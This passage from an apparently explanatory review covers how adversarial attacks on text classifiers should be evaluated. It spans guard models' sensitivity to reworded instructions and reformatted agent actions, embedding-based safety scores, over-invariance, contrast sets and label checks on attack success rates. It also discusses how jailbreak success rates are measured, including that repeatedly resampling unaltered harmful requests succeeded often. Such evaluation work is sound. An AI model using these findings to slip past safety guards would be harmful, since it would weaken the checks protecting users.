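The last four are purpose-built agent guards, and the others are general language models that the researchers prompted to act as guards. No general model's flip rate exceeded its placebo floor, the rate when only the spacing changed, by more than 1.4 points on average, although individual styles exceeded it by up to 2.3 points. Without the placebo, gpt-oss-120b would look by far the most sensitive to wording, but almost all of its flips also occurred when only the spacing changed.

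Translating the instruction had a larger effect than rewording it in English, a little over twice as large for each of the purpose-built guards. The test used only 58 instructions, so a few of them can strongly affect the results, and the researchers warn that their error margins are probably too narrow. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote most of the rewordings and was also one of the guards, which could have helped its score.

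### Why the two results differ

The most important difference between the studies is that Pinneri and Louizos reworded the text that the guard had to judge, while Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded an instruction that the guard may barely need. When they removed the instruction, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same output on all 3,660 comparisons. In about 60% of the steps, the agent's earlier reasoning or actions already restated most of the instruction. For these guards, a stable output after rewording may just mean that the instruction had little influence.

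*ToolRosetta* (2026) changed the judged action instead, rewriting it from the usual format into Python code or a shell command. With the shell form, TS-Guard's flips were 15.6 points above the placebo floor, compared with 1.4 when only the instruction changed. The other three purpose-built guards in the table wrongly blocked 27 to 47 points more of the safe actions. Gemini 3.8 Flash did not flip on the same benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 5 missed one more of the 352 unsafe steps. A new format is a bigger change than a paraphrase, but the comparison supports the idea that these guards are more sensitive to the form of what they judge than to the wording of the request.

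Flip rates also depend on how flips are counted. Each of the six rewordings flipped ShieldAgent's output on between 2.4% and 7.1% of steps. If a step counted as flipped when any of the six changed the output, as in the label flip rate, the total would be at least 7.1%, and as high as 30.6% if no two rewordings flipped the same step. For gpt-oss-120b it would be between 14.9% and 79.4%, although the placebo alone flips 12.7%. Pinneri and Louizos did not use a placebo, so their results can't separate the effect of wording from sensitivity to any change at all.

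The studies also tested different guards. The six in *Guarding the Meaning* were specialised models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger likewise found specialised guards among the least stable. The 36% to 75% from the paraphrase study therefore can't be assumed to hold for large general models, and Gemini's 0% doesn't show that guards are insensitive to the wording of the text they judge.

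### Closeness to an average safe response

Another way to judge safety is to measure how close a response's embedding is to the average embedding of responses known to be safe. Zanbaghi and colleagues proposed this score in 2025 to detect language models with hidden triggers. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested it on general safety data and found it a weak and sometimes inverted signal.

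If μₛ and μᵤ are the average embeddings of safe and unsafe responses, and every response's embedding z has length 1, the score z·μₛ/‖μₛ‖ averages ‖μₛ‖ for safe responses and μᵤ·μₛ/‖μₛ‖ for unsafe ones. The unsafe average can be higher. For example, if ‖μₛ‖ is 0.60, ‖μᵤ‖ is 0.64 and the cosine between μₛ and μᵤ is 0.97, safe responses average 0.60 and unsafe ones average 0.64 × 0.97, or about 0.62. This can happen when unsafe responses cluster more tightly, because the average of unit vectors is longer when the vectors are more similar.

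Kadadekar used four encoders and three datasets. On the two datasets with human labels, he compared safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts, so that the score couldn't separate them by subject alone. The average safe and unsafe embeddings were close in every test, with cosine similarities from 0.825 to 0.999.

| Score | Human-labelled data: AUC | Data labelled by a jury of language models: AUC |
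|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the average safe response | 0.457–0.545 | 0.358–0.405 |
| Position along the direction from unsafe to safe | 0.588–0.738 | 0.754–0.793 |

On the jury's data, closeness to the safe average had an AUC below 0.5, so unsafe responses usually scored as closer to "safe" than safe ones did. A simple classifier using 12 surface features, such as length and punctuation, did better than this measure with every encoder and dataset.

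The direction from unsafe to safe, μₛ − μᵤ, worked better than closeness to the average with the same embeddings. For the encoder MiniLM, it ranked the safe response above the unsafe one in 73.1% of 1,743 pairs, compared with 48.3% for closeness. As with the polarity of film reviews, the embedding contains the relevant signal, but overall closeness mostly measures other things.

Even this direction is far from a usable guard. With MiniLM and a threshold meant to let through 5% of unsafe responses, it accepted 17.0% of the safe responses in those pairs, compared with 6.1% for closeness to the average. The jury's data did not match prompts in the same way, so part of the direction's higher AUC there may reflect differences between prompts. Kadadekar's finding applies only to closeness to a single average, not to methods that model the spread of safe responses or guards that learn from both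 safe and unsafe examples.

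## What goes wrong when a classifier ignores changes that matter?

A classifier can lower its flip rate by ignoring changes in wording, including those that reverse the correct answer. This over-invariance improves its score on any test that counts every flip as a failure.

Suppose an evaluation calls a classifier robust if it gives the same output for every text whose cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.95. One review reads "I would recommend this hotel to anyone who needs a quiet room near the station." Inserting "not" after "would" turns the recommendation into a warning, but by the averaging formula for sentence embeddings, the two versions have a similarity of about 0.97. If the classifier is robust in this sense and right about the original, it must be wrong about the negated review:

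- Robustness requires f(x′) = f(x), and f(x) = o(x) because the classifier is right about the original.
- The negation changes the true label, so o(x′) ≠ o(x), and therefore f(x′) ≠ o(x′).

Better training can't fix this problem, because the argument applies to any classifier. Even a perfect classifier would change its output for the negated review and so fail the robustness test.

Raising the threshold above 0.97 would exclude the negated review, but also every faithful rewording that scores lower. As with the polar bear headlines, a threshold low enough to cover a paraphrase may also cover a negation. Tramèr and colleagues generalize this. Let ε* be the distance from an input to the nearest one with a different label, and suppose another input with the same label lies farther away. If the classifier's output is constant only within a radius smaller than ε* around the original input, the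 classifier may still be wrong about the farther input. If the radius is larger than ε*, it must be wrong about the nearer one.

### Provably robust and often wrong

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits. For at least 87% of the test images, the classifier was mathematically guaranteed to give the dataset's label even if someone changed every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of 100 test images, the researchers' program looked for the nearest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the test image within that limit.

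Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and ordinary digits. They saw a new digit in 37 of the 100 altered images. The classifier still gave the original digit for 96 of the 100 and agreed with the people on 63, the same score it would have got by never changing its answer. When one of the researchers altered images by hand, people saw a new digit in 88% of them, and the classifier agreed with people on only 12%. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it assumed that changes of up to 0.4 never alter the digit.

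Other classifiers built to resist small changes also did worse than an ordinary network. On the program's altered images in which people saw a new digit, the ordinary network's label matched theirs 51% of the time. The label from Binary-ABS, one of the most robust models by the usual measure, matched 8% of the time.

Ordinary tests missed the problem because all of these models were 99% accurate on unaltered digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the problem to features that work on the dataset but have little to do with the task. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that an image in this dataset shows an 8, and it still works after changes of 0.4 per pixel, but it presumably has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. A classifier that relies on such a clue is never penalised for it if the dataset has no in-between images.

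### Small edits that reverse the label

Review datasets have similar gaps because they rarely pair a review with a nearly identical one that has the opposite verdict. Gardner and colleagues' hand-edited contrast sets fill some of these gaps. Before editing, the experts list the abilities the dataset is meant to test. They don't look at a model's outputs while editing, since that would tailor the edits to one model's weaknesses.

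Edits to IMDB film reviews had to keep the text coherent and factually consistent. In one edit, a reviewer who was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick" by the end became "extremely amused" and felt "quite happy". BERT was 93.8% accurate on the original reviews and 84.2% on the 488 edited ones. To check that the edits weren't just confusing, some of the researchers labelled at least 100 reviews that others had edited. They scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions.

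BERT got both versions right for 77.8% of the reviews. Since it got 93.8% of the originals right, it was right about the original and wrong about the edited review in about 16% of cases. Because there are only two labels and the edit reverses the correct one, BERT must have given both versions of these reviews the same label. An attack that searches for flips would never report these cases of over-invariance.

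Scores dropped more on other tasks. On DROP, a reading test that requires counting and arithmetic, the model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. On Quoref, a test of working out whom a passage refers to, the model lost 15.1 points, but people also lost 6.8, so some of the edited questions were probably harder. Gardner and colleagues also point out that a contrast set can reveal a misplaced boundary but can't confirm a correct one, because nobody can label every text near the original.

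### Training on pairs with opposite labels

A few months earlier, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had paid crowdworkers to make the same kind of edit. The workers had to reverse the sentiment of an IMDB review while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. They spent about five minutes on each review. Some inserted a qualifier, changing "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". Others put scare quotes around the praise, or changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of 3 stars to 8.

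The researchers trained several classifiers using about 1,700 original reviews, a mix of originals and edited versions, or a larger set of originals. They tested each classifier on 488 originals and their edited versions.

| Classifier | Training reviews | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on word frequencies | 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% |
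| Recurrent network | 1,700 originals | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| BERT | 1,700 originals | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| BERT | 19,000 originals | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| Linear classifier on word frequencies | 1,700 originals and their edited versions | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Recurrent network | 1,700 originals and their edited versions | 81.5% | 92.0% |
| BERT | 1,700 originals and their edited versions | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The linear classifier did no better than guessing on the edited reviews, partly because it had learned to treat "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Someone who rewrites a negative review of a horror film as a positive one has no reason to remove the word "horror", so the classifier still counts it as evidence that the review is negative. Training on both the original and edited reviews removes this association, because "horror" then appears about equally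 often in positive and negative reviews.

The benefit extended beyond film reviews to Amazon product reviews, where BERT trained on both versions was 85.1% accurate, compared with 80.0% for BERT trained on the same number of originals. The gain on the edited reviews is harder to interpret, because the classifier trained on both versions may have learned some of the editors' habits, such as inserting "great" or "amazing". It did better on the edited reviews than on the originals, and BERT could tell the two kinds apart with 77.3% accuracy.

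Who writes the edits also matters. On the same test reviews and with the same setup, BERT lost 9.6 points on the edits by Gardner and colleagues' experts, compared with 4.9 on those by Kaushik and colleagues' crowdworkers. Minimal edits may not be the best for training. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, argue that they lead to simplistic changes, and had a language model write freer versions with the sentiment changed. Training on these improved sentiment classifiers on both familiar and new kinds of text, and in some settings worked better than training on the hand-edited reviews.

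The accuracy figures for the contrast sets and the crowdworkers' edits date from 2019 and 2020, so they don't show how often current language models make such errors.

### Training on texts that attacks have altered

Adversarial training adds altered texts to the training data with their original labels. If the attack changed a text's true label, training on that text makes the classifier over-invariant. For example, TextFooler's "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" would go into the training set as a positive review.

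Doubtful labels may be why BERT became slightly less accurate on ordinary film reviews when Morris and colleagues added TextFooler's texts to its training data. Based on the two label checks on short film reviews, about 600 to 4,200 of the 7,382 added texts would have had a doubtful label, or 3% to 25% of the enlarged training set.

Neither these texts nor the 825 strictly filtered ones made BERT significantly more robust, although Jin and colleagues had earlier reported an improvement from this kind of training. Morris and colleagues trained five models on each training set and found that robustness varied considerably with the random starting point and the stage of training. They suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model per set and seen an increase by chance. A clear improvement would still have been ambiguous, because a model that learned to ignore real changes of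 sentiment would also flip less often.

Hauser and colleagues achieved a much larger effect with less computation. During training, their program replaces up to 40% of the words in each text, choosing those that most affect the prediction. The replacements are neighbours whose counter-fitted cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.5, and the program favours the less similar ones because attacks do too. The altered copy keeps the original label. For each new text given to the trained classifier, the program makes eight copies, replaces a random 40% of the words in each (apart from common function words), adds up the classifier's scores and outputs the category with the highest total.

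| TextFooler's success rate | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| BERT trained on the altered copies | 52.4% | 29.8% |
| The same, with voting over eight copies | 3.9% | 4.4% |

The other attacks also succeeded less than 5% of the time, and accuracy on unaltered texts fell by less than one point. Training on 179,335 texts generated by TextFooler took six times as long on Yelp and didn't help: the attack success rate was 95.1%.

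These results show that the classifier's output is hard to change, but not that it is correct. Hauser and colleagues, whose raters had rejected most of TextFooler's replacements, concede that a text with 40% of its words randomly replaced may not be a valid input. They think replacing so many words is necessary only because attacks are allowed to replace as many.

The harm from voting depends on how many flips were correct. On Yelp, voting restored the original output for 85.3% of the texts that had flipped the retrained classifier, leaving 14.7% flipped. If more than 14.7% of those texts had really changed sentiment, voting must have replaced some right answers with wrong ones. The two label checks of TextFooler on IMDB reviews found that 7% and 59% of its texts had lost their original label. If the rate on Yelp was 7%, every flip that voting reversed could have been an error. If it was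 59%, and the sentiment had really reversed each time, voting replaced a right answer with a wrong one for at least 44 of every 100 flips. The risk is smaller on AG News, where the label is only the topic.

High accuracy on ordinary reviews doesn't rule out this harm, because few of them have a similarly worded review with the opposite meaning in the test set. Edited reviews like those of Gardner and colleagues would test the defended classifier better. Attackers could also do better than these figures suggest, since the attacks targeted the classifier without the voting step. Hauser and colleagues expect the whole system to remain difficult to attack but leave the question open.

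### Consistent answers that don't depend on the image

The same problem can arise when developers train a model to answer consistently, as with the guard models that learned to score paraphrases alike. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, studied it in models that answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as "Is there a pleural effusion?" They counted a flip if any paraphrase of the question changed the answer. They then asked again without the X-ray, and called an answer "Dangerous" if neither paraphrasing the question nor removing the image changed it.

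The tests covered two medical models, MedGemma and LLaVA-Rad, along with versions fine-tuned to give the same answer to every paraphrase of a question. The MIMIC-CXR test had 98 questions, with "yes" and "no" about equally common as the right answer. PadChest had 861, and the right answer was "yes" for 81% of them. LLaVA-Rad's results cover 78 MIMIC-CXR questions and 732 PadChest questions. The table counts every answer that stayed the same without the image, including those that flipped on a paraphrase.

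| Model | MIMIC-CXR: flip rate | MIMIC-CXR: same answer without image | PadChest: flip rate | PadChest: same answer without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 42.9% | 55.1% | 81.7% | 42.9% |
| MedGemma, a few layers tuned | 20.4% | 65.3% | 43.6% | 71.8% |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | 4.1% | 80.6% | 23.8% | 78.5% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 30.8% | 79.5% | 1.5% | 99.3% |
| LLaVA-Rad, tuned | 21.8% | 67.9% | 25.4% | 64.9% |

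On PadChest, the untuned LLaVA-Rad had the lowest flip rate, but 98.5% of its answers were "Dangerous". It was still 82.6% accurate, about what a model would score by always answering "yes". Confidence didn't reveal the problem either, since across the models tested on PadChest, "Dangerous" answers were on average more confident than answers that depended on the image but flipped on a paraphrase.

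Over the ten combinations of model and dataset, Sadanandan and Behzadan report a correlation of −0.89 between the flip rate and the share of "Dangerous" answers. Part of this correlation follows from the definition, because an answer that flips can't count as "Dangerous". Using the table's "same answer without image" figures instead avoids this and still gives a correlation of about −0.83. Without the two most extreme results, both on PadChest, the correlation weakens to about −0.5. The ten results also come from only two families of models.

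An unchanged answer doesn't prove that a model ignored the image, because with only two possible answers, a model that uses the X-ray will often give the same answer it would have given without it. When the researchers removed the image, LLaVA-Rad's probabilities on PadChest shifted, though rarely by enough to change the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore treat their measure as an upper limit on how much the models rely on the text alone.

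One reported paradox is that training models for consistency makes them rely less on the image. MedGemma fits this pattern on both datasets, but LLaVA-Rad doesn't. On MIMIC-CXR, tuning lowered LLaVA-Rad's flip rate and reduced its share of "Dangerous" answers from 65.4% to 56.4%. On PadChest, the tuned LLaVA-Rad flipped far more often than the original but gave fewer "Dangerous" answers.

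## How should an adversarial evaluation count a flipped prediction?

An attack success rate counts every flip as a classifier error, including flips that were correct because the edit had changed the true label. One remedy is to have people label a random sample of the flipped texts and multiply:

valid success rate = attack success rate × share of flips whose original label readers confirm.

### A worked example

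Suppose an attack flips the output on 850 of 1,000 correctly classified reviews, a success rate of 85%. Readers label a random sample of 100 of the 850 altered reviews and give 40 the original label. The valid success rate is 0.85 × 0.40, or 34%.

With a sample of 100 flips, the 95% confidence interval for the confirmed share is wide, from 31% to 50%. Multiplying both ends by 0.85 gives a valid success rate between 26% and 42%. The uncertainty in the 85% adds almost nothing to this range. If readers labelled 400 flips and confirmed the same share, the range for the valid success rate would narrow to between 30% and 38%.

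Some altered texts have no clear label. If readers confirm the original label for 40 texts, choose the opposite label for 35 and can't decide about 25, counting only the confirmed labels gives 34%, while also counting the undecided texts as classifier errors gives 55%. Evaluators should publish all three counts so that others can choose which rate to use.

Readers also mislabel texts that nobody has altered. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* reports that readers gave the expected label to 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the altered ones. If readers are equally accurate on both kinds of text, the formula that corrected GPT-4o's consistency rates gives an estimate of about 22% changed labels, compared with 28% before correction. The correction requires the same pool of readers to label the originals too.

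The valid success rate measures the result of a particular attack run, so it doesn't capture every error the classifier makes. Most attacks stop at the first flip. If that edit changed the true label, the flip is correct, and the search never reaches a later candidate that might have exposed a real error. The rate also doesn't measure over-invariance, which an evaluator has to test separately with edits that change the label.

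### Attacks that trade places

Mozes and colleagues compared film reviews altered by people with reviews altered by programs. Readers rated the sentiment of every altered review, so the paper's figures give valid success rates directly.

| Who chose the words | Attack success rate | Sentiment kept, among flips | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |
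| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| GeneticAttack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |

TextFooler overtakes SememePSO, and people drop from third place to last. With 170 reviews, the 10-point gap between TextFooler and SememePSO is larger than chance would usually produce, but chance could explain the 7-point gap between people and BAE, so their order is uncertain.

Herel and colleagues use a similar measure, the "real" attack success rate, which counts a flip only if readers agree that the meaning survived. On short film reviews, TextFooler flipped more outputs with Google's encoder than with their own encoder, SPE, but its real success rate was lower with Google's. Each estimate of the real rate comes from 100 pairs of texts, which gives intervals of about 33% to 51% for Google's encoder and 53% to 69% for SPE. SPE probably did better because it rejected more bad candidates,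 so the search continued until it found flips that readers accepted.

Multiplying an attack's success rate by the share of its paraphrases that keep the original label can show whether more successes make up for lower quality. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) describes fine-tuning a paraphrasing model to fool classifiers. In a small check on sentences about finance, the original model's paraphrases always kept the label, while the fine-tuned model's kept it only 59% of the time. But the fine-tuned model succeeded about eight times as often, so it produced about 4.7 times as many valid successes (8 × 0.59). The paper also notes that researchers have no "standard settings" for measuring how often labels survive, so such percentages are hard to compare between studies.

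### What to ask the readers

An evaluator first has to decide whether the altered text must keep its meaning, as in a test of a translation system, or only its label, as in a test of a sentiment classifier. *EST-PRM* (2026), a stress test of models that score the steps of a mathematical solution, reports both. After one type of edit, the final answer was unchanged in 99.2% of the solutions, and the reasoning was still valid in 96.4%.

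The most direct way to check a label is to have people do the classifier's task. For *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), a study of reading comprehension, two annotators read each altered passage and answered the question about it, or left it blank if the passage no longer contained the answer. When they disagreed, a third annotator answered too. For a sentiment classifier, readers would label one review at a time, and no reader would see both versions of a review, because someone who sees both may judge the edit instead of the text.

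Raters need to see both the original and the altered sentence to judge whether the meaning changed, and the wording of the question matters. Herel and colleagues asked whether two sentences "have similar meaning". This is close to the wording that Morris and colleagues warned against, so the real success rates may be too high. Morris and colleagues also suggest mixing in easy items with known answers, so that researchers can discard ratings from careless raters.

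Annotators should not know which attack produced a text. The three annotators for *EST-PRM* knew neither the type of edit nor the model's scores, and they agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82). They read 500 of the 5,000 altered solutions. The final evaluation excluded 313 solutions as invalid, so the researchers must have found most of these another way, presumably with an automatic check.

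Small samples can mislead when researchers use them to choose what to test. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) covers 23 persuasion techniques for rewriting true and false claims. The researchers checked 30 claims per technique by hand and kept the 15 techniques that preserved the correct verdict in more than 80% of cases. Together, those 15 preserved it in 90.22%. But a technique that preserved the verdict for 24 of 30 claims would be dropped, even though its true rate could be anywhere from 63% to 90%. The 90.22% is also probably a little too high, because it comes from the same claims used to select the techniques.

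Evaluators also need to report how they combined the readers' answers and how much the readers disagreed, because a new panel could reverse many 3–2 decisions.

### When the check favours one attack

Readers' errors distort a comparison most when they are more common for one attack than for another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, analyse this problem for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make an AI system comply with harmful requests. If α is the true success rate, a judge reports on average

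TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. The formula also works for a check of flipped labels, with α as the share of flips that are valid.

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two AI systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's true and false positive rates are 0.76 and 0.16 on the first system and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't make two measured rates comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method. The same applies to human readers, who may find one attack's clumsy English harder to label than another's fluent sentences.

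### Separating the search from the filters

A new attack often combines a new search method with new filters, so a higher success rate could come from either. Jin and colleagues reported a higher rate for TextFooler than had been reported for GeneticAttack, but TextFooler accepted replacement words with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5, while GeneticAttack's threshold was 0.75. To compare the search methods, Morris and colleagues ran both with the same filters on 1,000 short film reviews.

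| Filters | TextFooler's search | GeneticAttack's search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's filters | 91.1% (77 queries per review) | 95.0% (3,226 queries) |
| TFAdjusted's strict filters | 10.6% (27 queries) | 12.0% (4,432 queries) |

GeneticAttack's search did better than TextFooler's with both sets of filters, which reverses the apparent ranking. But changing the search moved the success rate by only 1.4 to 3.9 points, while changing the filters moved it by more than 80. The 1.4-point difference is within the margin of error. The 3.9-point difference is also uncertain, because TextFooler scores 86.6% on the same dataset in the paper's main results, which means that two runs of what appears to be the same attack differ by more than the two searches do.

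Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, extended this comparison to more search algorithms, also with a fixed number of queries. When texts are long or time is short, they recommend ranking the words and replacing them in order, as TextFooler does. Otherwise, they recommend slower methods that keep several candidate texts at once.

The query limit and the length of the texts can matter as much as the algorithm. Asthana and colleagues allowed 500 queries per text, and TextFooler flipped 94% of short SST-2 reviews but only 51% of IMDB reviews. Ranking the words of a 231-word review takes almost half of those queries. Mozes and colleagues used TextFooler's default settings and flipped 99.4% of their IMDB reviews, although their classifier was also different. The software matters too, since Asthana and colleagues got a 57% success rate on IMDB when they ran the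 attack TextBugger from one open-source library and 79% when they ran it from another.

Attacks being compared should also get the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study in which one jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and another, GCG, on 31%. The first method sampled 392 responses per request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the second sampled only one. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat up to 50 times each, at a setting that makes its responses vary widely, 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had reached 88%, with a different judge. A new attack should therefore beat repeating the unaltered request the same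 number of times.

An evaluator who uses a similarity filter needs to name the encoder and its threshold, and state whether the filter compares each new version of the text with the original or with the previous version. TextAttack's documentation recommends basing thresholds on human evaluation.

### Models that write text

A translation has no label that flips, so an evaluator has to judge how much worse it became. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, compare the damage to the output with the damage to the input. Let s_src be the similarity between the original and altered inputs, from 0 to 1. Let s and s′ be the similarities between a reference translation and the model's translations before and after the edit. The relative loss in the output is

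d_tgt = (s − s′)/s,

or zero if the translation did not get worse. The attack succeeds if s_src + d_tgt > 1, which means that the output lost more than the input did.

Like a label check, this criterion can change a ranking. Michel and colleagues attacked a recurrent network that translated French into English. Unrestricted word replacements lowered the translation scores slightly more than swapping letters inside words did (0.256 against 0.236), but the letter swaps kept the input closer to the original (0.866 against 0.743). Adding the two figures for each attack gives 1.10 for letter swaps and 1.00 for unrestricted replacements. Across their models and language pairs, only letter swaps consistently averaged above 1.

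These scores use chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters two texts share. chrF matched French speakers' ratings of the altered inputs better than two standard alternatives did, but the correlation was only 0.586. In one example, the attack misspelled two words of "C'était en Juillet 1969", and the translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". A French reader could easily understand the altered sentence, but its similarity to the original was only 0.54. The measured loss in the translation was zero even though the month had disappeared.

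The criterion can also count a correct translation as a failure. Suppose that adding a negation gives an input similarity of 0.90, and that the model translates the new sentence perfectly. The translation now differs from the reference for the original sentence, so its score might fall by 15%. The total is 1.05, which counts as a successful attack. Human ratings of the input would change this result. On Michel and colleagues' scale of 0 to 5, a sentence with the same topic but a different meaning gets a 1. Rescaled, that is 0.2, and the total drops to 0.35.

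*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis that includes this work, notes that other researchers have adapted the framework to further tasks. Michel and colleagues point out that classification needs a new threshold. A flip is a total loss of the output, so d_tgt is 1, and at the original threshold of 1 every flip passes unless the input similarity is exactly zero. Raising the threshold to 1.9 would require an input similarity above 0.9, which is a similarity filter again. A label check avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a similarity score.

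### When validity matters less

Some evaluations don't need a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt testing that looks for an "existence proof", an example showing that a system can fail in a certain way. Someone still has to confirm that the example is a real failure, but the test doesn't need a random sample.

Real attackers may also care little about exact meaning. Asthana and colleagues expect many to use whatever public tool is convenient, and a spammer can tolerate awkward sentences as long as readers understand the offer. Morris and colleagues mention people who share illegal PDFs and don't mind altered text if its meaning survives. These are good reasons to drop requirements about grammar or style, but an evaluation still needs to check the label.

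A drop in accuracy on odd text can matter even without an attacker. A company whose customers write hurriedly or in a second language needs a classifier that can label clumsy reviews correctly. If an edit cannot change the correct label, as with extra spaces, having a person check the label adds little. Typing errors usually leave the correct label unchanged too, but not always.

In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP's text encoder to resist altered wording. They chose character edits, arguing that word replacements often change a text's meaning, and cited an attack whose developers found that 56.5% of its edits did so. Their training keeps the embedding of an edited sentence close to that of the original. With one changed character per text, it raised accuracy under attack on AG News from 44.5% to 63.3%.

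Changing one character can turn a word into a different one, and an image generator will then draw a different object. During training, Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore prohibited edits that create new English words. Retraining the text encoder without this rule lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 74.7% to 65.5%. They did not apply the rule when testing text classification, so some edits in the AG News test may have created new words, though changing a single word rarely changes an article's topic.

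The 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* accepts invalid words and grammatical errors only when the goal is a more robust model. Such errors are less of a problem in training than edits that change the correct answer. When Michel and colleagues trained their French-to-English network only on sentences with unrestricted replacements, its score on ordinary text fell from 55.67 to 53.39. Training only on letter swaps left it at 55.60. Mixing in the original sentences removed most of the loss from unrestricted replacements, but the network still resisted letter swaps no better than before.
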